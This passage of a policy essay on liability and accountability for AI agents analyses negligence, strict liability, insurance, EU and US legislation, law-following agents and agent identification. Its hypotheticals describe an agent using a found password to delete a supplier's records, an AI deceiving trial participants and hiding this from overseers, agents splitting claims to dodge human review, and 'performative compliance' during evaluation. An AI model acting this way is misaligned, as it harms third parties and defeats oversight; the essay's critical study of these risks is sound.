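The last column assumes that each defendant chooses whatever costs it less. In negligence cases, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. By that test, a developer is careless and owes damages only if it skips the $5,000 precaution. It therefore takes the precaution, and the supplier bears the cost of the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, the developer pays for those accidents too. It still takes the precaution, because its total cost is $7,000 with it and $10,000 without it.

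So far the two rules prevent the same accidents, but their effects differ once the supplier has to prove its case. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see". If only 40 per cent of suppliers in this position could prove negligence, skipping the precaution would cost the developer $4,000 on average, so the developer would skip it. Under strict liability, the supplier must still show that the model caused the loss. If 80 per cent could do so, the precaution would save the developer $6,400 and remain worth taking.

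Strict liability also gives developers a reason to adopt precautions that nobody uses yet. Suppose a new technique would cost another $1,000 and reduce the chance of a break-in from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent, saving $1,500 in expected losses. A strictly liable developer would adopt it. Under negligence, the developer is already safe from liability, and a court is unlikely to call it careless for ignoring an untested technique.

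Finally, strict liability raises the agent's price. Leaving aside its other costs, the developer has to charge the shop $5,000 under negligence and $7,000 under strict liability. A shop that would gain $6,000 from the agent buys it only at the lower price. The higher price is more accurate because it includes the $2,000 risk to the supplier.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants liability to be the main way of governing frontier AI. The legal basis would be an old rule about abnormally dangerous activities, a class in which *Your AI Breaks It?* places frontier AI development. Under this rule, people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful, because these activities are uncommon and stay dangerous however well someone manages them. Hawthorne similarly suggests in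 *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework for agents if reasonable care cannot remove the danger to third parties.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats AI risk as a negative externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who create it. A government can tax carbon dioxide because a ton of it does roughly the same damage wherever it comes from. But nobody can say in advance how much risk one training decision adds, so an AI risk tax would be guesswork. After an accident, a court can often identify which system did the harm. Weil also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

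Like the shop, a large developer might be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A developer worth $100 billion could pay only a tenth of the damages for a $1 trillion catastrophe, and there might be no working courts to order it to. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting participants for a clinical trial it is running. It deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers, and the drug harms 100 of them at a cost of $100,000 each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. A jury might also find that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each injured participant could recover another $20 million in punitive damages.

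American courts would resist this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the ordinary damages will satisfy due process. Weil's multiple is 200. He acknowledges both obstacles and thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules on malice.

The example also assumes that a near miss always comes to light. If only one deployment in ten led to a near miss that came to light, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times as large. The jury's estimate of the 0.2 per cent would also be shaky. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate earlier and with less information. That is fair, but a regulator does not have to use its estimate to set the amount one company must pay.

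The break-in at the supplier could count as a near miss if it showed that the model would do the same to a hospital or a power company. Weil concedes that a model with no such warning signs poses a difficulty. He also concedes that liability works poorly across borders and cannot deal with indirect harms, such as when a released model helps rivals catch up and so pushes everyone to be less careful.

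### Insurance

The law can give a judgment-proof party a reason to be careful by requiring it to buy insurance. The shop would not buy it voluntarily, because without precautions a policy covering the full $1 million would cost at least $10,000 a year, and the shop's own expected payment is only $200. If the law required the policy, the premium would be about $10,000 without precautions and $2,000 with them, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The shop would then spend $5,000 on precautions to save $8,000 in premiums.

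This works only if the insurer can tell whether the shop has taken the precautions. If it can't, every shop pays the same premium and none has a reason to spend the $5,000. The supplier gets its money, but break-ins are as frequent as before. Inspecting a few developers is easier than inspecting thousands of shops, which is a reason to require developers to buy the insurance.

Weil would require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead. The insurer would act as a check on a developer that is too optimistic about its own model, and the developer would pay the premium before any accident. Weil rejects the approach of the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their liability,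 because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses, the kind he most wants AI developers to worry about.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably will not work without liability, because a developer that owes victims nothing has little to insure. Uncertain liability is also a problem for insurers, who need some idea of how often they will have to pay. According to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, models fail unpredictably, which makes it difficult to show that a harm was foreseeable or clearly caused by a human action.

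### The two EU directives

The European Union has already made software companies liable without fault, though mostly for the benefit of consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. A directive alone does not let one private party sue another, so if a country misses the deadline, claimants there would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

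The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component. An injured person could therefore sue both the agent provider and the model's developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU may have to pay. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

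The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

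A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. It can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect came from software or updates under its control. It cannot use a contract to exclude its liability.

None of this helps the supplier if it is a company, because only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. It covers the loss of data only if nobody used the data professionally. A family could therefore have a claim if an agent deleted its photographs.

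The EU's other draft law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault under national law, which businesses can bring as well as consumers. Claimants could have sued developers, providers or users for any kind of harm that national law recognised. They would still have had to show carelessness, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that the carelessness had caused the system's output, though defendants could have rebutted this. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

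### The US administration's preference for lawsuits

American product liability law is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding whether AI models count as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court held that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design rather than its expression. The court did not decide whether the developer was liable.

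The Trump administration wants to rely on cases like this rather than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best served if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also prefers existing liability law. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

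Officials disagree on who should pay. Bessent wants the AI's creator to be liable, whereas FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson would pursue the person who used it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who is responsible for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. If he is right, some victims will have nobody to sue unless the law changes.

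### Three American proposals

Members of Congress have drafted bills to close this gap. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He has since announced a separate bill with Senator Chris Murphy on models' hacking capabilities.

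The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four kinds of claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The first two depend on carelessness. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a claimant alleging defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes two ways around this. The claimant could argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", or ask the court to infer a defect because the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not due solely to other causes. The supplier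 would probably use the second, because the password that the shop left in reach was another cause of the break-in but not the only one.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines "developer" broadly enough to include the agent provider. Developers could defend themselves by contesting the defect, the alternative design or the causal link. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was a party, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. If the developer could not be held to account, the deployer would be liable in its place and could seek repayment from it later. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability under the Act would be unenforceable.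 Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering a system there.

The bill refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the committee's summary gives the private right to sue to "an individual, or a class of individuals", so a corporate supplier might have to persuade an attorney general to sue for it. The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg thinks may raise due process concerns. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* reports that a broader draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, from March 2026, would also allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, while overriding individual states' AI regulation.

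Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further in the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. The draft covers harm that agents do to others, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This removes the main defence in a negligence case and would bring the supplier close to the last row of the table, provided that the final text covers financial loss and the supplier can prove that the agent caused it.

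The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act, 2026), a model bill for US states, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. A developer could not argue that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, but it could argue that its contribution was too remote to be a cause.

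Deployers and users would be exempt from the ARCH Act but not from other law, and contracts requiring them to indemnify the developer would be void. The supplier's $1 million loss is far below the Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage. If the same model deleted the records of more than 1,000 such suppliers in a year, the total might pass the threshold, assuming that courts treated the records as property. For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute has drafted a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), which would treat developers as manufacturers and share liability along the chain.

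### What developers do not control

Critics of developer liability point out that deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions. Suppose the shop could spend $50 to move its password somewhere safe, which would reduce the remaining chance of a break-in from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent and expected losses by $1,000. If the developer pays for every break-in, the shop saves nothing by moving the password. Even if the shop is also liable, it saves only $20, because it cannot pay more than $20,000.

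Supporters can reply that the developer would now want the password moved and could make that a condition of sale, or stop the agent from using passwords that its user has not approved. This is plausible when the developer sells directly to shops, but less so when it sells access to a provider and never learns what the shop has connected. The AI LEAD Act seems too lenient on deployers here. A deployer that carelessly leaves a powerful access token in a file, as PocketOS did, has neither modified the system nor intentionally misused it, so it would drop out of the federal case if a solvent developer were part of it.

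Developers have the least control over open-weight models, which they publish for anyone to download. They cannot see how people use such a model, correct it afterwards or withdraw it, and they have no paying customers to help cover the cost of insurance. The ARCH Act would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified versions. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. It is hard to call the ARCH rule unfair merely because the developer lost control, since the developer chose to publish the weights. The rule could still stop developers from publishing models that do far more good than harm.

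Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* argues that software has grown quickly behind an implicit "liability wall", with companies sharing risk mainly through contracts, and that broad tort liability could halt that growth. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that differing state rules would hurt small developers most, which Weil (2025) disputes in *The Case for AI Liability*. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) considers some harm inevitable as the use of AI grows, because AI, like humans, makes imperfect decisions. Developers under strict liability would therefore always have some accidents to pay for.

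In the supplier example, strict liability would go wrong if the agent's work also benefited outsiders. A shop that gains $6,000 from an agent will not buy it for $7,000. If the work also brings other people $1,500 in benefits, the total gain is $7,500 and the shop ought to buy it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm to outsiders but receives nothing for benefits to them. Weil would subsidise the useful work directly rather than excuse developers from compensating victims. That is the better policy if governments can identify the right work to subsidise, but this is hard when the same model writes software, chases refunds and does research.

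Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to such benefits. He also fears that liability will discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, since an internal report about break-ins could become evidence against them. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, so he wants regulation that requires government bodies or neutral experts to check their work.

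He would nevertheless change negligence law in two ways that would help the supplier considerably. First, courts would let people recover for economic loss when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Second, when a model's behaviour resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A human who used someone else's password to delete a company's records would probably be committing a crime, so the supplier could take its claim against the developer to a jury without first obtaining evidence of the developer's internal practices.

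## The case that agents themselves must be bound by law

Even if the developer compensates the supplier for the break-in, the supplier doesn't get its records back. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would prefer that the agent refuse to break in. They propose that the law impose duties directly on agents, and that developers and deployers design agents to obey those duties even if the user orders otherwise.

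They present this as a complement to liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) names two situations in which lawsuits are likely to be inadequate. In the first, the user is a government, which is often immune from suit. In the second, the agent behaves much worse than its user, for example by using criminal means to carry out an innocent request. The shop owner who asked for a refund is in the second situation.

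### Illegal orders and illegal means

A law-following agent is loyal to its user within the limits of the law. It refuses an illegal order, such as "break into the supplier's system", and it refuses to use illegal means to carry out a lawful one, such as "get my refund". O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so benefits its user. A henchman would often obey the law, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But it would break the law whenever it expected that its user would gain and nobody would find out.

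An AI henchman, meaning an agent willing to break the law for its user, would in some ways be a better accomplice than a human. It would not testify against its user in return for a shorter sentence, its memory could be erasable, and it might hide a crime even from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. Some customers would want such an agent, so competition between developers will not reliably produce agents that follow the law.

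Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which is hopeless for a rule such as "take reasonable care". Language models can instead read the statute itself. The 2025 article cites a test in which GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, and current models are far more capable.

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey only some laws, with priority given to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They think the case is strongest in government. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably cover the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the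 prisoner might have no claim, because the relevant US civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the state is immune, and the agent deceived the medical staff. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about how well liability would work against private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than government employees.

### Duties without rights

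For this to work, the law must treat the agent as what O'Keefe and colleagues call a legal actor, meaning that it has duties and its actions count legally as its own. It need not have any rights. A legal person usually has both rights and duties, but a comatose patient has rights and practically no duties, and a legal actor would be the reverse. The only historical precedent O'Keefe and colleagues mention is slavery, which they reject as a model. They leave open whether some AI systems might one day deserve legal protection.

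The argument for giving agents duties is that they can understand a legal rule and change what they do because of it. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

Agency law also relies on human agents having duties of their own. An employee may refuse an illegal order and is personally liable for following one. A business that replaces the employee with software loses that safeguard. The law already builds legal compliance into another artificial entity, the corporation. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and directors who deliberately make it do so breach their duty to the company.

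A company, however, has money to lose and directors to disqualify, while an agent without property cannot pay a fine. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore place a second duty on people to make sure their agents are law-following. The proposal is less radical than it sounds, because in practice the agent's duty would work much like a product safety standard with existing law as its content.

For crimes that require knowledge or intent, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring the agent's state of mind from evidence, as courts do with people. If someone gave the agent a file saying the password was for the supplier's staff only, a court could treat the agent as knowing this. Its instructions, its written reasoning and studies of the model's inner workings might also be evidence. The agent's state of mind may not matter for some purposes. For example, making a false written statement to obtain property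 can be a crime, but only if the person knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. An agent that never makes false statements when seeking property complies with that law whether or not it can know anything.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) recommend objective standards, which judge conduct from the outside, instead of looking for the agent's state of mind. In their view, AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that depends on intention may let the people who use them escape liability.

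The law can deal with the question of a program's intention in two ways. It can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ignore intention and compare the conduct with a standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done. Both methods are old. In a contract dispute, for example, a court asks how a reasonable person would have understood a party's words, whatever that party privately meant.

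In the refund example, a court assessing intent would examine the agent's messages and reasoning for signs that it meant to harm the supplier. It might find only that the agent was trying to finish its task. An objective standard would let the court decide the case without a theory of machine minds. The court would ask whether someone could reasonably expect harm from using another company's password and deleting its records, and whether the shop, the agent provider and the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent this.

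Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law is often more lenient with people. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the speaker understood that the words were threatening. Otherwise, fear of prosecution might stop people from saying lawful things. This reason does not apply to today's AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

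O'Keefe and colleagues would place duties on the agent itself, while Ayres and Balkin always hold the people and organisations behind it responsible. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. The two proposals are still compatible, because O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an objective test might be the best way to judge an agent's conduct.

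Foreseeability remains a problem under objective standards. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injury under US negligence law, argues that it misallocates responsibility to excuse developers because the route to the harm was novel or obscure. This is persuasive if the developer knew that its agents sometimes misuse passwords, but less so if nobody has seen that kind of harm before. In that case, a design that prevents illegal acts in general would be more useful than a standard of care.

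### Testing before deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents in some high-stakes settings, above all in government, to reach a minimum score on a test of whether they follow the law before they can be deployed. They are unsure how far to extend this to private companies, because requiring approval for every agent could obstruct innovation and restrict personal liberty. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. The law could also let people cancel contracts if they were induced to sign by an agent that would break the law for its user.

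An agent that scores well in testing could still commit many crimes. Suppose an agent refuses 99 per cent of the illegal shortcuts in a test, and a million shops each give it 100 tasks a year. If one task in 10,000 offers such a shortcut, the agent will meet 10,000 of them a year and take about 100. A tester would need about 30,000 varied cases without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent takes fewer than one in 10,000 of the shortcuts it meets.

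Even that calculation holds only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in the test. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys while being evaluated and stops when oversight weakens. Experiments already provide some evidence of this risk, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods give no strong guarantee of lawful behaviour. Hernandez Delgado would therefore combine tests designed to detect performative compliance with monitoring after deployment and limits on what the agent can do. A deployment test seems worth having alongside those measures, but a regulator who relied on the score alone would be taking a large risk.

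### Legal personhood

A more ambitious idea is to make the agent a legal person. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) objects that agents today cannot own assets, enter contracts or receive payments without a human sponsor, and proposes giving them digital identities and their own cryptocurrency wallets. An agent recognised as a legal person could in principle buy insurance and be sued, and a victim would not have to work out which of several humans was to blame. Burgess imagines the law changing gradually, treating an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual.

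The main danger is that personhood would shield the people behind the agent. Suppose the shop owner could register the refund agent as a person, give it $5,000 and leave it solely liable for its actions. Any supplier claim could then recover at most $5,000, whereas today the supplier can pursue the shop's $20,000.

Companies also limit their owners' liability, but people run them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. For two thousand years, she writes, non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they can act in practice without legal status, and sometimes without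 an identifiable human responsible for them.

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute in 2022, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognising it. These laws do not obviously prevent a state from giving agents duties, since a legal actor, as O'Keefe and colleagues use the term, is not a legal person.

The law can get most of the benefits of AI personhood without granting it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay would attribute this conduct to people or institutions, potentially including developers, deployers and users, and keep personhood for humans and the entities that the law designates as persons.

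Even the agent's separate pot of money does not require legal personhood. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, which are not legal persons but have segregated assets and need a regulator's approval to operate. Under a similar scheme, a developer would have to set money aside for each agent, and victims could claim against that money. But Hernandez Delgado also chose these models because the people connected with them are not automatically liable. That would bring back the liability shield, unless the fund added to human liability instead of replacing it.

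### Which law, and whose interpretation

O'Keefe and colleagues assume US jurisdiction in their examples. But a shop in Madrid may use an American agent to pursue a supplier in Singapore. If the agent had to obey the laws of every country it might affect, each government could restrict users everywhere. The agent might refuse to help a Spanish journalist criticise a foreign king because the king's country forbids it.

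Requiring agents to follow only a short list of laws makes such conflicts rarer, since most countries prohibit acts like breaking into computers. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online version of the proposal, therefore covered only "some defined set" of rules. It also answered the objection that an agent that follows human preferences will obey obviously good laws anyway. An agent that followed the preferences of humanity in general would do so, but the agents on sale work for particular users, some of whom want to commit crimes.

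Agents will find it harder to follow the law when it is unclear. An agent could predict how a court would rule, which would leave the final say with human judges. It would have to make that prediction without counting on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, and the method would help little with the many rules on government conduct that never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that an agent may sometimes have to run a legal risk. In doubtful cases, the shop's agent could stop and explain the problem to the owner. If the owner then told it to go ahead, they could hardly claim later to be surprised by the result.

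Perfect obedience is also undesirable. Legislators often write rules more broadly than they expect them to be enforced, and some disobedience helps the law change. An agent that refused to copy a newspaper article for a colleague would be stricter than almost any office worker. Limiting agents' duties to serious laws avoids most of these problems, but someone still has to decide which laws qualify.

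The proposal is weakest when laws are unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to the values of AI companies because elected legislatures make it and courts resolve disputes about it. They cite Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, apparently because it was tuned to show diverse groups of people. But Hernandez Delgado notes that laws can lag behind society and reflect the biases of dominant groups, and the democratic argument does not apply under a dictatorship. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want law to be the only constraint, so an agent could also refuse to carry out a lawful atrocity, but that would not help a dissident whose agent refused to publish a banned leaflet.

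The power to interpret the law would also become more valuable. A single judge's ruling could change how every law-following agent behaves, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges randomly chosen from around the country. They leave open whether a US president, who can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, could override an agent's refusal. In the private sector, many questions would never reach a judge, and the developer's interpretation would prevail by default because the developer trains the model. Companies would then regain some of the influence the proposal was meant to take from them.

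Finally, an agent could obey the letter of a law and defeat its purpose, like the agent that splits a $10,000 refund claim into eleven small ones to avoid human review. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent must understand a law's purpose to avoid this, and that doing so takes the moral and social judgement that following the law was supposed to make unnecessary. This is partly right, but finding the purpose of an approval rule is a much narrower task than deciding what is good. An agent that can read the rule can usually tell why the threshold is there, and courts regularly work out a statute's purpose using its text and history.

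### The refund request again

A law-following agent in the supplier example would have found the password and not used it. It might have written to the supplier again, warned the owner that the password was in an unprotected file, and suggested small claims court. If the owner had replied "use it anyway", the agent would have refused.

Suppose instead that the supplier had given the shop the password a year earlier to check on deliveries. Logging in might then have been lawful, and the agent could reasonably have been unsure. Deleting the order records would still have been illegal, so the agent could have avoided the $1 million loss without deciding whether logging in was lawful.

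If the agent broke in despite its design, the supplier would again have to sue the shop, the provider or the developer, because the proposal does not by itself change who is liable. Ramakrishnan proposes allowing recovery for economic loss. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that courts could treat using a henchman as an automatic breach of the duty of care. A developer that recklessly failed to make its agent law-following might also owe punitive damages.

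An official test could, however, make the shop harder to sue. An owner who bought an agent that had passed could argue that they had taken reasonable care. The supplier would then need a claim against the provider or developer, or a fund that had to pay for any illegal act by the agent. A fund of $1 million would cover the supplier's whole loss. If the fund held only $50,000 and the supplier could not claim from anyone else, the supplier would recover five per cent.

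## The case for identifying agents and logging what they do

After the break-in, the supplier may have only an access log showing a login with a valid password. The supplier cannot tell from the log that an agent logged in, that the agent was working for the shop, or that the shop had never given it permission to delete anything. Until the supplier finds this out, it has nobody to sue. Making developers strictly liable would not help, because the supplier would not know whose model the agent was running.

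Some researchers conclude that agents should identify themselves and leave records. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define "visibility" as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. They assess three ways to get this information. An agent identifier is a checkable label that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as it takes them. An activity log is a time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, tool calls and actions, which investigators can read afterwards.

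Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who also worked on that paper, has another reason for wanting visibility. Employers can question employees, reward good work and dismiss dishonest staff. According to the summary in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Kolt doubts that such incentives and oversight will work on AI agents, because it is hard to establish what information an agent has or how much discretion, and it may not act in its user's best interest. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he points out that developers can make agents automatically record everything they do, which is an advantage over human staff. He wants visibility in addition to liability.

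The argument for identifying agents and logging what they do is that every other remedy needs this information. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, for example, relies on audit trails, which exist only if someone has kept them. But the shop would still lack the $980,000 after being identified, and Chan and colleagues accept that people harmed by agents may have no power to act on what they learn.

### What an agent identifier contains

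The simplest identifier shows only that an AI agent is involved, which may be enough for a person who wants to know whether they are chatting with a machine. A more specific one identifies a single running agent, so an investigator can connect several complaints about it. The identifier could be an extra line of data in a request to a website, or a watermark in an image. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents might attach identifiers only to significant actions, such as purchases, and that only some parties might be able to see them. For example, a bank might see which agent made a payment, while the recipient might not.

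Further information can go on an "agent card". The card for the shop's refund agent might describe the underlying model and its test results, the tools the agent can use, the task and limits the owner set, and the companies involved. If people reported that an agent was running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on its transactions to the card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

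Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), published in April 2025, also uses the term "agent card", but for something more limited. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe A2A's card as a file listing an agent's capabilities and how to authenticate with it, which other agents use to decide whether to give it work. They say delegation through A2A still lacks a verifiable way to establish who is accountable.

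### Who vouches for the identifier

Programs that visit a website usually identify themselves with a short text called a user-agent string, but a dishonest program can send a false one. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) therefore consider the string inadequate for telling a website whom an agent represents.

A digital signature solves part of this problem. The issuer of an identifier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of the identifier. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the text, and the check fails if even one character has changed. To stop an impostor from using a copied identifier, the website can send the agent a random number and ask it to sign that number with the agent's own private key.

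The issuer of an agent's ID could be the agent provider, a company that already handles logins for other websites, or an independent body like the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the domain registrar GoDaddy proposed linking agents' names to internet domains.

A signature proves that the issuer made a statement, but not that the statement is true. An issuer that has checked the shop's company registration can tell the supplier where to find the shop, but one that has only confirmed an email address can't help much if the address belongs to a free account in a false name.

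Issuers could become too powerful. Chan and colleagues warn that if banks and online shops accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to use those deployers even if the deployers logged far too much or did not support the users' language. They suggest Let's Encrypt as a model, a non-profit that issues free website certificates automatically. They would also consider requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, or keeping them voluntary and taking compliance into account when deciding a user's liability.

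A free and automatic issuer would reduce both cost and gatekeeping. But Let's Encrypt can be free and automatic because it checks only that an applicant controls a web address. Checking who owns a business takes more work, and gives the issuer more information and more reasons to turn people away. Requiring such checks therefore makes sense for moving large sums of money, but not for looking up train times.

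### Passing permission from user to agent

An identifier shows which agent is acting, but not what its user has allowed. Many people now give an agent their own password. Two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warn in *Back to the Future* that the service may then be unable to tell the agent from the human. They also criticize long-lived access keys, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it and people often leave copies in unprotected files, as PocketOS did with its token.

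The usual tool for sharing access is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a calendar app, for example, read a user's flight bookings without having the airline password. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, explains that OAuth fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the user to one app. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to either let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a key that grants far too much access.

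South and colleagues would extend OAuth with a delegated credential, a signed and limited permission showing that a user authorised an agent to do certain things. In the refund example, it would work as follows:

1. The shop owner logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token identifying the owner.
2. The owner registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets its own identity token. The agent provider's software could do this in the background.
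3. The owner signs a delegation token that refers to both identity tokens. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a service can check whether the owner has withdrawn it.
4. When the agent contacts the supplier, the supplier's system checks the signatures, the expiry date and the limits before letting it in.

The delegation token refers to the other tokens by their hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a longer text, and changing the text almost certainly changes the hash. The supplier's system can therefore detect if anyone attaches the owner's permission to a different agent.

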